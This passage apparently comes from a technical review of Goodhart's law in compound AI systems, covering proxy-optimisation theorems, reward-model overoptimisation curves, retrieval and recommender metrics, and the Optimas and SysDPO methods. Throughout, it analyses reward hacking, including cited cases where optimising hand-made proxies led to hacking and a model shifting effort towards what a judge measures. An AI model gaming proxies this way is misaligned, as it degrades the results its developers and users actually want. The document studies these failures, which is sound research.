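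El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from this case. If the overall correlation between measure and goal is ρ, selecting a fraction smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1) can do harm. By this rule, the smallest safe selection is about the top half at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

In other settings the rule is too strict. The correlation in the worked example is 0.71, for which the rule permits no selection, yet the best of a few dozen heavy-tailed candidates is far better than a random one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang themselves give a case with power laws for both goal and discrepancy where the strong effect begins only when selection reaches about one candidate in four million. If the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy, the correlation among the top candidates approaches 1, because the highest scores mostly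 reflect true value.

All but one of their theorems assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. The exception is a worst case in which the discrepancy has an average of zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, but a heavier tail where the goal is lower. Selecting on the measure then drives the goal's average value towards minus infinity. Independence is a strong assumption for a component, because a judge may make its largest errors on the drafts that are most fluent and have the least content.

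Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption, though only for two specific forms of dependence. In the first, goal and discrepancy are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. As the threshold m rises, the average goal among candidates above it approaches

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If the goal varies more than the discrepancy (a > b), the average goal is positive and grows without limit, even though the correlation among the top candidates goes to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. If a is smaller than b and c is below −a, the average goal falls instead. But such a measure correlates negatively with the goal from the start, so a basic check would reveal the problem.

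In the second form, the goal follows an exponential distribution. The discrepancy follows a power law and tends to be large when the goal is low. The goal's average value then falls to zero, its minimum. It falls faster when the discrepancy's tail is lighter, whereas results for independent errors would suggest the opposite. So tail thickness alone doesn't determine how bad the outcome is.

The two papers also use the labels differently. Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" to mean that the average goal falls to its minimum, and "weak" to mean that it stays below some level short of its maximum.

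| Goal | Discrepancy | Average goal under ever harder selection | 2024 label | 2025 label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent | Keeps rising | Weak | Benign |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential, independent | Levels off below the maximum | Weak | Weak |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law, independent | Rises, then returns to the unselected average | Strong | Weak |
| Exponential | Power law, larger when the goal is low | Falls to its minimum | Not studied | Strong |

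### When no behaviour can exploit a proxy

The tail theorems describe averages over random candidates. A stricter question is whether there is any pair of behaviours that the proxy ranks the wrong way round, since a strong enough optimiser might find it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, answer it for environments with finitely many states and actions. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. Two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains π and π′ such that

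J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Otherwise they are unhackable. A reward function is trivial on the set if it gives every policy in the set the same score, and two reward functions are equivalent if they rank the policies in the same order.

Their main theorem is that, in any such environment, two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on a set of policies must be equivalent on that set if it contains an open set. A set is open if, for every policy in it, all sufficiently small changes to that policy's probabilities stay inside the set. The set of all stochastic policies contains an open set, so every non-trivial proxy on it is either hackable or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

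A proxy can rank individual strategies correctly and still misrank a random choice between them. Suppose a retriever has three search strategies with true values of 0, 6 and 10, and a proxy scores them 0, 4 and 10, which keeps them in the right order. A retriever that picks the worst or the best strategy by coin toss averages 5 on both measures. The proxy ranks this coin toss above the middle strategy (5 against 4), while the true values rank it below (5 against 6). Such reversals are impossible only if the proxy equals the true value multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant.

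The result is more encouraging for finite sets of policies, where every reward function has a second one that is non-trivial, unhackable with respect to the first and not equivalent to it. The original theorem required only that two policies differ in their visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that the visit counts must also not all lie on one line. The original condition is insufficient when there are only two policies, because any proxy that tells them apart must either agree with the true ranking or reverse it.

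Skalse and colleagues illustrate the finite case with a robot that can clean any combination of three equally valuable rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Roughly, a proxy is unhackable if the things it omits are together worth no more than the least valuable thing it includes.

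A non-trivial proxy that ranks policies differently from the true objective is therefore safe only over a restricted set of policies. Excluding poor policies or very random ones is not enough, because in either case the remaining set still contains an open set. Difference rewards avoid this problem because they rank all of a component's policies in the same order as G.

The theorem doesn't show that hacking will happen, because a single reversed pair of behaviours makes a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to find it. The theorem also counts behaviours that score badly on the proxy but would be excellent by the true objective, and optimisation rarely finds those. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and others in which optimising hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

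### What the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens to the things a proxy omits. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the agent's proxy covers only J < L of them. Increasing any attribute raises the person's utility but also uses more of a limited resource, so the agent eventually has to give up some of one attribute to get more of another.

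If the agent's optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. This happens because, while an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the agent can reduce it and use the freed resources for something the proxy rewards.

Whether the person ends up worse off depends on two further conditions. First, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach at least that level must be closed and bounded, so that going too far in any direction becomes either infeasible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if resource use and utility are each a sum of separate terms for the attributes, the resources needed for an extra unit of an attribute never fall too low, and the utility an attribute adds per unit of resource falls towards zero as the attribute grows. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.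 If both conditions hold, optimising any fixed proxy that is continuous and rises with each of its attributes eventually pushes utility below any given level.

One example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the system starts with 3 each of revenue and engagement quality and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 18. If the proxy covers only revenue and engagement quality, optimisation ends with 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. Utility can rise before then, while the system is still correcting its shortage of revenue and engagement quality.

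The loss stops at 14.1 because pushing an attribute below zero would also use up resources in this example. Many local objectives have a similar floor. If a retriever fills ten places with near-copies of one passage, diversity cannot fall any further, so the report is worse by a limited amount. Unbounded losses require an attribute that can keep getting worse, such as the harm caused by an agent's actions outside the system.

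### What composition adds

In the three-stage calculation, each stage's value did not depend on what the other stages did. But in a real pipeline, an optimised component sends other components inputs unlike those they were tuned on. Suppose the errors are again normally distributed, but the writer performs worse on unusual passages, which reduces the system's value by a tenth of the square of the retriever's score.

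With no selection, the net value is −0.20. It rises to 0.55 for the best of 10 candidates, then falls to 0.48 for 100, 0.17 for 1,000 and −0.26 for 10,000. On its own, the retriever would have kept improving at every step, so no test of the retriever alone would reveal this decline.

A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how severe this can be when a measure is based on a wrong estimate of how its surroundings will react. A recommendation algorithm with one adjustable setting serves users whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen, and the measure is based on too low an estimate of how fast they drift. Across 100,000 settings, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal. The highest goal score available was 56,539.

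Developers who optimise a component against a simulation of its neighbours run the same risk. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a counterpart of the unhackability theorem for models of how an environment responds. On any set of policies containing an open set, any two non-trivial, non-equivalent models give opposite answers about which policy is better for at least one pair. Restricting the component to a finite set of policies guarantees that a safe but imperfect reward function exists, but it does not guarantee the same for environment models.

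Optimisation also shifts effort within a component. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that people with several tasks move effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang (2026) apply this result to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. In their model, an agent divides a limited budget of effort among several qualities of its output, with diminishing returns on each. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how far the agent's behaviour is driven by the evaluation rather than by the designer's goals it adopted in training.

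For example, suppose a writer has 100 units of effort to divide between fluency and faithfulness to its sources. Each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and total quality is their sum. The judge measures only fluency. With λ at one half, the writer's effective weights are 1 for fluency and 0.5 for faithfulness. The best split for those weights is 80 units on fluency and 20 on faithfulness, which gives a total quality of 13.4. An even split would give 14.1.

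### Does hacking grow without bound as tools are added?

Wang and Huang go further and claim that as an agent gets more tools, "hacking severity increases structurally and without bound". They base this on five axioms they consider very hard to deny.

The first axiom, that quality has several dimensions, is safe for any task of interest. The second is that the evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has. Wang and Huang accept that the count of dimensions depends on who is counting, and that formal verification might cover them all. A bigger problem is that they treat any single overall score as covering only one dimension. If that score were G itself, maximising it would direct effort correctly across every dimension. Whether a score directs effort correctly depends on how it weights the dimensions, which can't be determined from the number of values it contains.

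The third axiom is that the agent responds to evaluation, which must be true if training works at all. But the proof also relies on a more specific assumption, that the agent weighs measured and unmeasured qualities according to a fixed λ. The fourth axiom, that resources are limited, applies to all computation. Limited resources force a trade-off only to the extent that effort on one quality doesn't also improve another, and Wang and Huang acknowledge that such overlaps reduce the distortion.

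The argument depends mostly on the fifth axiom, which says that a constant fraction of all pairs of tools interact and that each interacting pair adds a dimension of quality. If every pair interacts, 10 tools have at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools have at least 5,050. Wang and Huang justify the axiom by arguing that a multi-tool system would be pointless if its tools never interacted. But that doesn't rule out systems where each tool interacts with only a few others. If each of 100 tools interacts with five others, there are 250 interacting pairs instead of 4,950, and the number of pairs grows in proportion to the number of tools.

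Wang and Huang conclude that the share of dimensions covered by evaluation shrinks towards zero as the number of tools grows. They add the premises that each dimension needs its own minimum investment and that total investment grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. The first premise need not hold, because one end-to-end test can exercise many interactions at once.

Distortion need not keep growing even if coverage does vanish. The final step relies on distortion rising steadily as coverage falls, which their earlier proposition does not prove and their own model can contradict. If we keep the writer's settings but use many equally important qualities and a fixed weight on each measured one, the agent loses 5.1% of the total quality it could have achieved when half the qualities are measured, 3.5% when 10% are measured, and 0.5% when 1% are measured. The loss shrinks because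 an evaluation that covers very little diverts only a small share of effort from everything else.

This counterexample works because the agent gives some weight to the designer's goals. If it responded only to its score, which the proposition excludes, 90% of the achievable total would be lost when 1% of the qualities were measured. The argument is therefore most worrying for components trained hard on narrow scores. As a direct test, Wang and Huang suggest giving the same model larger sets of tools and checking whether the unevaluated qualities get worse. They do not report having run it.

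### Measured curves of true against proxy score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* provided the first systematic curves of this breakdown in 2022. Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels. They measured optimisation pressure by KL divergence, which tracks how far the language model's outputs had moved from its base distribution. Reinforcement learning moved the outputs further than best-of-n selection did for the same gain, but the relationship between proxy and gold scores was similar for both methods.

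For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows a simple curve, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) restates as

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero where log d = α/β, so the whole gain is gone when d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak.

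Gao and colleagues found that α and β varied smoothly with the size of the proxy, which let the researchers predict the gold score that would result from optimising against a new proxy. Larger language models gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, but their gold scores peaked at about the same KL divergence.

The 2024 paper tested the curve on methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The curve again fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The evidence for a rise and fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for this particular formula. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

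In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give a scaling law that relates performance to both optimisation pressure and the amount of preference data used to train the proxy. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation and held for both best-of-n selection and a method that shifts the model's output probabilities directly.

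*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies judges that give their verdicts as text, as the judge in the research assistant might. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed better with the gold model on a fixed test, but usually did worse than judges that didn't reason once their scores were used for training. Partly trained judges sometimes produced better results than fully trained ones. Larger judges continued to help even when they were bigger than the model they were training. These results come from one domain and a few training methods, but they are evidence against choosing a local objective by its accuracy on existing outputs.

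All four studies used another model as a substitute for the truth, and the optimised model worked alone. The curves therefore don't include an optimised component's effect on its neighbours, which was enough to create a peak in the retriever example.

### Can developers locate the breaking point in advance?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* claims that nobody can do this for general-purpose AI. Its argument relies on the tail theorems, under which the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy. The paper concludes that nobody can know this tail because nobody can write the goal down as a formula. It considers the strong effect a plausible default because a proxy for human preferences leaves many dimensions unconstrained.

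Even when nobody can write a goal down, people may still be able to recognise it and label examples. In the opening calculation, errors larger than four standard deviations occur about once in 16,000 candidates under the normal distribution and once in 160 under the heavy-tailed one. A sample of 1,000 labelled passages would contain about six such errors in the heavy-tailed case and almost certainly none in the normal case, so a developer could see signs of the heavy tail before any selection takes place.

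The argument is stronger for rarer flaws. If one draft in 10,000 exploits a weakness in the judge, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing it, while a system that picks the best of 10,000 drafts has a 63% chance of including such a draft among its options. To rule out such flaws, a developer needs to label at least as many outputs as the system will choose from. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because it can make a rare behaviour common or produce one that almost never occurs in the base distribution.

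*Take Goodhart Seriously* also says that the strong effect is avoided only if the discrepancy has a thinner tail than the goal. This condition is too strict, because when both are normally distributed with the same spread, harder selection keeps improving the true value. The paper acknowledges that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions, so they cannot establish what is typical.

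Developers can sometimes forecast the curve, as Gao and colleagues' predictions show, at least when they have a gold model and the new proxy resembles ones they have already measured. For a component in a narrow system, developers can instead raise the number of candidates in steps and measure G on the winners after each one.

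## Fixed component metrics and local rewards learned from the whole system

Engineers often optimise a component for a standard metric from its own field, such as relevance for a retriever or detection accuracy for a self-driving car's sensors. Such a metric is easy to compute because it doesn't depend on the rest of the system, but for the same reason, an output that scores higher on it can lead to a lower G. Engineers can instead learn the local objective by running the whole system on a sample of the component's outputs, seeing which ones lead to a higher G, and training a model to predict this.

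### Retrieval relevance and answer quality

In retrieval-augmented generation, a retriever finds documents and a language model uses them to produce an output. *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Salemi, 2024) tested how well different methods of scoring the retriever track the quality of that output. The tests covered five datasets of questions, factual claims and dialogues. For each query, the retriever fetched 50 Wikipedia passages, and T5-small, a language model with only 60 million parameters, wrote the output.

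The table gives the agreement between retrieval score and output quality as Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two measures rank everything in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. The ranges cover all datasets, two retrievers and several ways of combining the labels into a score.

| What makes a document count as relevant | Kendall's tau with output quality |
|---|---|
| Human annotators marked its page as a source | 0.01 to 0.22 |
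| A language model judged it relevant | −0.04 to 0.19 |
| It contains the correct answer | 0.22 to 0.41 |
| T5-small does well when given it alone | 0.30 to 0.64 |

The metric in the second row is close to the local objective of our research assistant's retriever, and its tau never rose above 0.06 on four of the five datasets. The last row is Salemi's own method, eRAG, which labels each document by running the downstream model on it. Its agreement with output quality fell as the number of documents grew, because eRAG scores documents one at a time while the model uses them together.

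These correlations show that relevance was a poor guide to output quality, but they don't show that a retriever with better relevance scores made the answers worse. T5-small is also far weaker than current models, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

Later work kept the idea of scoring documents by their effect on the model. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025) proposes a metric that separates how much each passage helps the model from how much the passage distracts it. The metric weights both effects by the passage's position, and a linear model can learn the weights by predicting the accuracy of the final answer. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) adds that the same evidence can be useful to one language model and not to another, so the right target for a retriever depends on which model reads its results.

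Retrieval still matters. In *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the same 8-billion-parameter model's average answer score on a standard set of questions was 0.33, 0.40 or 0.48, depending on which of three retrieval methods it used.

A retriever can also find every necessary document and still not help, because the system has to fit the results into a limited context. *Recall Is Not Enough* (Bala, 2026) measured this on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one document. The model could read only 160 tokens of evidence. Even when the retriever found every necessary document, the step that packs text into the context dropped the answer 27% of the time, although in a minority of these cases the answer was still there in paraphrase. When the answer was dropped, the model's response matched the reference exactly 11% of the time,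 compared with 50% when the answer survived.

On another dataset, Bala compared two packing methods. One included 5.4 percentage points more of the necessary documents than the other, but its answers were not measurably better. They scored 0.8 points lower, which is within the margin of error.

Bala recommends checking whether the correct answer appears in the text the model reads, which predicts answer quality much better than the retriever's recall. But this check would be a risky local objective for a system like the research assistant. The extra documents in the second experiment mostly supplied intermediate steps in the reasoning, not the answer. A packing step optimised to pass this check could discard such documents, and the graders would then find the report unsupported.

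*Optimas* provides weak evidence that a better retrieval score can accompany worse answers. Wu and colleagues varied how many passages a retriever returned for HotpotQA questions. Returning more passages can never lower recall, the share of necessary documents found, but the answer score G fell from 0.365 with 10 passages to 0.347 with 25. The drop may be noise, since G also fell by 0.017 between two and three passages and then recovered.

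### Candidate generators and rankers

Large recommendation systems commonly work in two stages. Several fast components, called nominators, each pick candidates from a pool of items, and a slower, more accurate ranker chooses among them. In *Exploration in two-stage recommender systems*, Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2020) found that stages that each work well alone can fail when combined. Even if a method of trying out new items is near-optimal in a single-stage system, the average loss per recommendation may never shrink when both stages use it.

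A year later, Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems*, proved that the data used to train a nominator can determine whether the system works. In their simplest example, one nominator always offers item 1 and another chooses between items 2 and 3. The second nominator predicts rewards from only two of the three relevant features. On those two features, item 1 is the exact opposite of item 3, so the nominator can't predict the rewards of both items correctly.

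| Item | True reward | Prediction after training on all items | Prediction after training on items 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.375 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.375 | 1 |

Training on all items halves the nominator's total squared error, from 1.56 to 0.78, but makes the whole system worse. The nominator now offers item 2 instead of item 3, so even a perfect ranker can earn only 0.5 instead of 1.

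Training each nominator only on its own pool isn't a general solution. In a second example with four items, it lowers the nominator's squared error on that pool from 1.86 to 1.76, but the system earns at most 0.75 instead of 1. In both cases the error measures accuracy across many items, while the system needs the nominator to put the best item first.

These are constructed examples. In experiments on synthetic data and Amazon product reviews, Hron and colleagues also saw the opposite, with poor nominators doing little harm. If a tenth of all items tie for best, ten nominators choosing at random from separate pools will offer at least one of them about 65% of the time, and the ranker can then pick it. As the number of nominators grew, the source of most of the system's losses shifted from the nominators to the ranker.

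Their remedy was to learn which items each nominator should specialise in. This improved recommendations in most settings, but not with the smallest training sets. They did not test it on a production system.

### Detection accuracy and driving

Standard scores for object detection penalise similar mistakes equally wherever they occur. A detector that falsely detects a car directly in front of the vehicle scores about the same as one that falsely detects a car 30 metres behind it, although only the first mistake would cause emergency braking.

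In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) built a score that accounts for the consequences of detection errors. They trained a planner on recorded trajectories to predict where a car will drive given the objects around it. To score a detector, they ran the planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, then measured how much the predicted positions differed, so a perfect detector scores zero.

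When Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles from each scene, the standard score hardly depended on which ones were missing, but the planner-based score got worse when they were close or fast. The researchers then selected 75 scenes in which the two scores gave opposite rankings of how dangerous two sets of detection errors were. In 79% of 730 responses, people's rankings matched those of the planner-based score.

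This is evidence about human judgements of danger, and comments from some participants suggested they had misunderstood the task. Nobody measured actual driving, so the study does not establish that a detector with a better standard score drove worse. When the researchers added random errors of increasing size, the two scores moved closely together, so the standard score was a reasonable guide to that kind of error. The scores disagreed in scenes selected to show disagreement, and optimisation can select such cases too.

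*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) notes that the planner-based score for the same detections can change when the planner changes, so scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner. Any local objective measured through the rest of the system has the same limitation.

### How Optimas learns local rewards

Optimas (Wu et al., ICLR 2026) learns a local reward for each component and updates it as the system changes. It represents a pipeline as a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows show where each component's output goes and never form a loop. The research assistant is a chain from retriever to writer to checker, but Optimas also allows graphs that branch and routes that differ between inputs.

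Each component has settings that developers can optimise, such as a prompt, a model's weights, the number of passages to retrieve or the choice of language model. Each also has a local reward gᵢ(x, y), which scores an output y given the component's input x. To save memory, the local rewards share one language model with 8 billion parameters, each with its own small final layer.

Wu and colleagues call a local reward aligned if, for every input and every pair of outputs y and y′,

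gᵢ(x, y) ≥ gᵢ(x, y′) implies E[G | x, y] ≥ E[G | x, y′]

The expectation averages over the random behaviour of the downstream components, with their settings fixed. This is almost the factored condition, except that two outputs leading to the same average G may receive different local rewards. Optimising the local reward may therefore favour one output over the other, even though the choice makes no difference to the system.

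To learn such a reward, Optimas runs the system up to the component in question and samples two outputs. It estimates the average G that follows from each by running the downstream components, and labels the better output y⁺ and the other y⁻. It then trains the local reward to minimise

loss = −log σ(gᵢ(x, y⁺) − gᵢ(x, y⁻))

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). The loss is large when the local reward ranks the pair the wrong way round, and small when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin.

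### A preference pair for the retriever

Suppose a user of the research assistant asks whether a medicine is safe during pregnancy, and the retriever produces two sets of passages. Set A contains ten near-copies of a health website's summary. Set B contains two clinical reviews, an official warning and several pages that match the question less closely. A relevance model gives A the higher score.

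Optimas would now run the writer and checker four times on each set. Suppose graders accept one of the four reports based on A and three of the four based on B. The estimates of G are 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B, so B becomes y⁺ and A becomes y⁻.

If the local reward starts out close to relevance, it might give A 1.2 and B 0.4. B's score minus A's is then −0.8, and the loss is −log σ(−0.8), or 1.17. Training raises B's score and lowers A's. If B rises to 1.1 and A falls to 0.5, the difference is 0.6 and the loss falls to 0.44. After many such pairs, the local reward should reflect general patterns, such as a preference for independent sources over copies.

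However, the labels are noisy. If the true acceptance rates were 0.4 and 0.6, a comparison based on four runs each would favour the wrong set 17% of the time and tie 23% of the time. More runs would help but take more compute. For its product recommendation system, Optimas allows one full run for each output in a pair, so it relies on errors cancelling across many pairs.

A trained local reward can score new outputs without running the rest of the system. Optimising the recommendation system took the equivalent of about 310 full runs. Collecting the initial pairs took 120, updating the local rewards took 100, and checking proposed changes took 93.

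### Updating the system and its rewards

Once the local rewards are trained, Optimas repeatedly picks a component at random and optimises it against its own reward. It optimises a prompt by generating a few candidates and keeping the one with the highest average local reward. It trains a model's weights with reinforcement learning. It makes choices such as which language model to use by sampling options with a probability that rises with their local reward. It limits the number of optimisation steps so that the component's outputs stay close to those the local reward was trained on.

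Optimas then runs the whole system on 20 validation inputs and accepts the change only if total G goes up. After an accepted change, it collects new preference pairs and retrains the local rewards on both the new pairs and stored older ones.

This retraining is necessary because local rewards come to disagree with G as other components change. Suppose an accepted update makes the writer read only the first four passages, which reduces errors on most questions. The official warning is seventh in set B, so the writer no longer sees it. Graders now accept only 15% of reports based on B, compared with 25% for A. The retriever and its passages haven't changed, and the retriever's old reward still ranks B first, so optimising the retriever for that reward would now make the system worse.

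The stored pairs stabilise training but slow the correction, because their labels come from the earlier writer. If most of them favour sets like B, a small batch of new pairs may not reverse the ranking. Wu and colleagues varied the number of new inputs used after each change on HotpotQA. Final scores were 0.277 with 10 inputs, 0.282 with 20, 0.266 with 30 and 0.253 with 40. More new data did not consistently improve the score, but the differences are too small to show how much updating the system needs.

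### Results on five benchmarks

Wu and colleagues built a pipeline for each of five benchmarks and compared Optimas with other optimisation methods. The scores are percentages except in the third row, which uses a ranking measure, and the fourth, which uses word overlap. Both of these are scaled to 100.

| Benchmark | Test items | Unoptimised | Best other optimiser | Optimas | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
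| Amazon (product recommendation) | 99 | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 | 14.3% |
| PubMedQA (medical questions) | 500 | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 | 1.8% |
| STaRK-Prime (biomedical search) | 96 | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 | 22.1% |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 100 | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 | 12.4% |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 70 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 | 9.0% |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 11.92% over the best baseline, but two of the figures in that average use a weaker baseline. On Amazon, 14.3% is the gain over the unoptimised system, and the gain over the best other optimiser is 10.7%. On BigCodeBench, the unoptimised system beat every other optimiser, and the gain over it is 6.1%. With these corrections, the average is about 10.6%.

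Some of the gains also come from very few test items. On Amazon, Optimas got about 24 of 99 recommendations right and the unoptimised system about 21. On BigCodeBench, the difference was less than two programs out of 70. The gains on STaRK-Prime and HotpotQA are more convincing, although the researchers let DSPy, the strongest other method on both, change only the instructions in prompts. DSPy normally also chooses worked examples to include. Optimas could also tune the number of retrieved passages on HotpotQA and the weights for combining two scores on STaRK-Prime.

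Another method, hierarchical behaviour cloning, used the same preference pairs but rewarded each output for its similarity to the preferred one, so comparing the two methods isolates the effect of the local objective. Rewarding similarity can favour outputs that resemble a good one but lack the detail that made it good. Three of the five systems performed worse with this method than with no optimisation. Scores fell from 33.8 to 21.2 on HotpotQA, from 36.7 to 27.8 on BigCodeBench and from 40.7 to 37.0 on STaRK-Prime.

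Optimas was the only method that improved all five systems. Given two outputs of a component, Optimas's local rewards gave the higher score to the one with the higher average G in 77.96% of cases. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge with 20 examples, did so in 49.52%, which is no better than guessing. The accuracy of the learned rewards ranged from 65% on PubMedQA to 91% on BigCodeBench.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

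Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, Optimas converges to a configuration that no change to a single component can improve. As the citation-format example showed, such a configuration can still be much worse than the best one.

The theorem assumes that continuous settings stay within a bounded range and that each component has a unique best setting for any settings of the others. Uniqueness is unlikely for prompts, because two wordings can produce equally good results. The proof also assumes that every step finds the component's best setting under a perfectly aligned reward. In practice, Optimas tries three prompts at a time and uses rewards that misrank roughly a fifth of pairs.

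The proof also has a gap in the step from single inputs to averages. The alignment property compares outputs for the same input, but Optimas chooses the prompt with the highest average local reward across inputs. The proof assumes that a prompt with a higher average is at least as good on nearly every input, which doesn't follow.

Suppose a new retriever prompt changes the results for two questions as follows.

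| | Change in local reward | Change in G |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | +3 | +0.05 |
| Question 2 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Average | +1 | −0.10 |

The local reward moves in the same direction as G on each question, so this case is consistent with perfect alignment. But the average local reward rises while average G falls.

This can't happen if changes in local reward are proportional to changes in G, with the same factor for every question. Another result in the same paper implies this proportionality, but only if the probability of labelling one output as better is σ(α × the difference in average G), with the same α throughout. If the labels were always correct, the loss would fit the local reward to the order of the outputs but not to the size of the differences between them. With a limited number of runs, the labels will contain errors, but nothing ensures that the errors occur with these probabilities.

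The validation check offers some protection because it measures G directly, but it uses only 20 inputs. Suppose the system succeeds on half of all inputs and a change doesn't affect that rate. If results before and after the change are independent, the new version will score strictly higher 44% of the time, and Optimas will accept it. A change that lowers the success rate from 50% to 40% will pass about 21% of the time.

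The published results are consistent with some changes having been accepted by luck. On the validation inputs, G rose by an average of 41.7% over its starting value. On the test sets, even the three largest gains over the unoptimised systems average only 31%.

### How much optimisation the learned rewards can withstand

Ranking accuracy measures how well the local reward ranks outputs sampled from a component in its current state. It is weak evidence of how the reward will perform on outputs that strong optimisation has selected or produced.

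Ranking accuracy can be a misleading measure of robustness, as the earlier example of picking a passage by a noisy score shows. With normally distributed errors, the score ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. With heavy-tailed errors of the same standard deviation, it ranks 79% correctly, because most of its errors are smaller. But choosing the top-scoring of 10,000 candidates gives a much worse passage on average when the errors are heavy-tailed. A score with 78% accuracy could have either kind of error.

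Wu and colleagues varied the quality of the local reward and optimised a component with each version. For both components they tested, better ranking accuracy generally led to a higher G. This supports using ranking accuracy to compare local rewards under the mild optimisation that Optimas applies.

Results for stronger optimisation are limited. On HotpotQA, the final score was 0.282 with three candidate prompts per step, 0.195 with five, 0.297 with seven and 0.241 with ten. The scores do not rise or fall steadily, and ten candidates is still a small number. All four scores are below the 0.338 that the unoptimised system reached in the main comparison, so these runs must have used a different setup.

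In the experiment that varied the number of retrieved passages, the local reward was highest with five passages and G was highest with ten. The two measures ranked 17 of the 21 pairs of settings in the same order. Choosing the setting with the highest local reward would have given a G only about 1% below the best available, but there were only seven settings to choose from, and none was disastrous.

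A local reward can also track G accurately and still encourage something people don't want. On HotpotQA, the reward for the component that writes the answer came to favour short outputs, and the optimised prompt explicitly limited their length. This happened because G was the F1 score, which combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is a two-word name, giving just the name scores 1. An eight-word answer that includes the name scores 0.4, even if the extra words are true and useful.

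Wu and colleagues fairly present this as evidence that developers can interpret what a local reward has learned. Developers can see the preference directly by comparing the scores of shorter and longer versions of the same answer. But retraining on more preference pairs would only strengthen that preference, because the fault is in G.

### Training on preferences between whole runs

*Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses no local rewards. Its method, SysDPO, extends direct preference optimisation (DPO) to complete runs of a system. DPO trains a model on pairs of outputs, making the preferred output more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the model before training.

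The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of each component's output given its inputs. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the loss is

loss = −log σ(β Σᵢ [log(pᵢ(yᵢ⁺)/p̄ᵢ(yᵢ⁺)) − log(pᵢ(yᵢ⁻)/p̄ᵢ(yᵢ⁻))])

Here yᵢ⁺ and yᵢ⁻ are component i's outputs in the preferred and rejected runs. pᵢ is the component's current probability of producing an output from the inputs it received, p̄ᵢ is the same probability before training, and β sets the strength of the preference. Each component's parameters appear only in its own term, so training can update all the components from one judgement of the final results.

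This prevents local rewards from drifting but brings back the noise of the team game, since training makes a retriever's good output less likely when the writer spoils the run. The theory behind the method assumes unlimited data in which every combination of intermediate and final outputs can occur.

The version described so far needs a record of the intermediate outputs. A second version works from ordinary preference data, which contains only inputs and final responses. It generates a few likely intermediate outputs and adds up the probabilities of reaching the final response through each. It generates new intermediate outputs after every update, so they always reflect the current upstream component.

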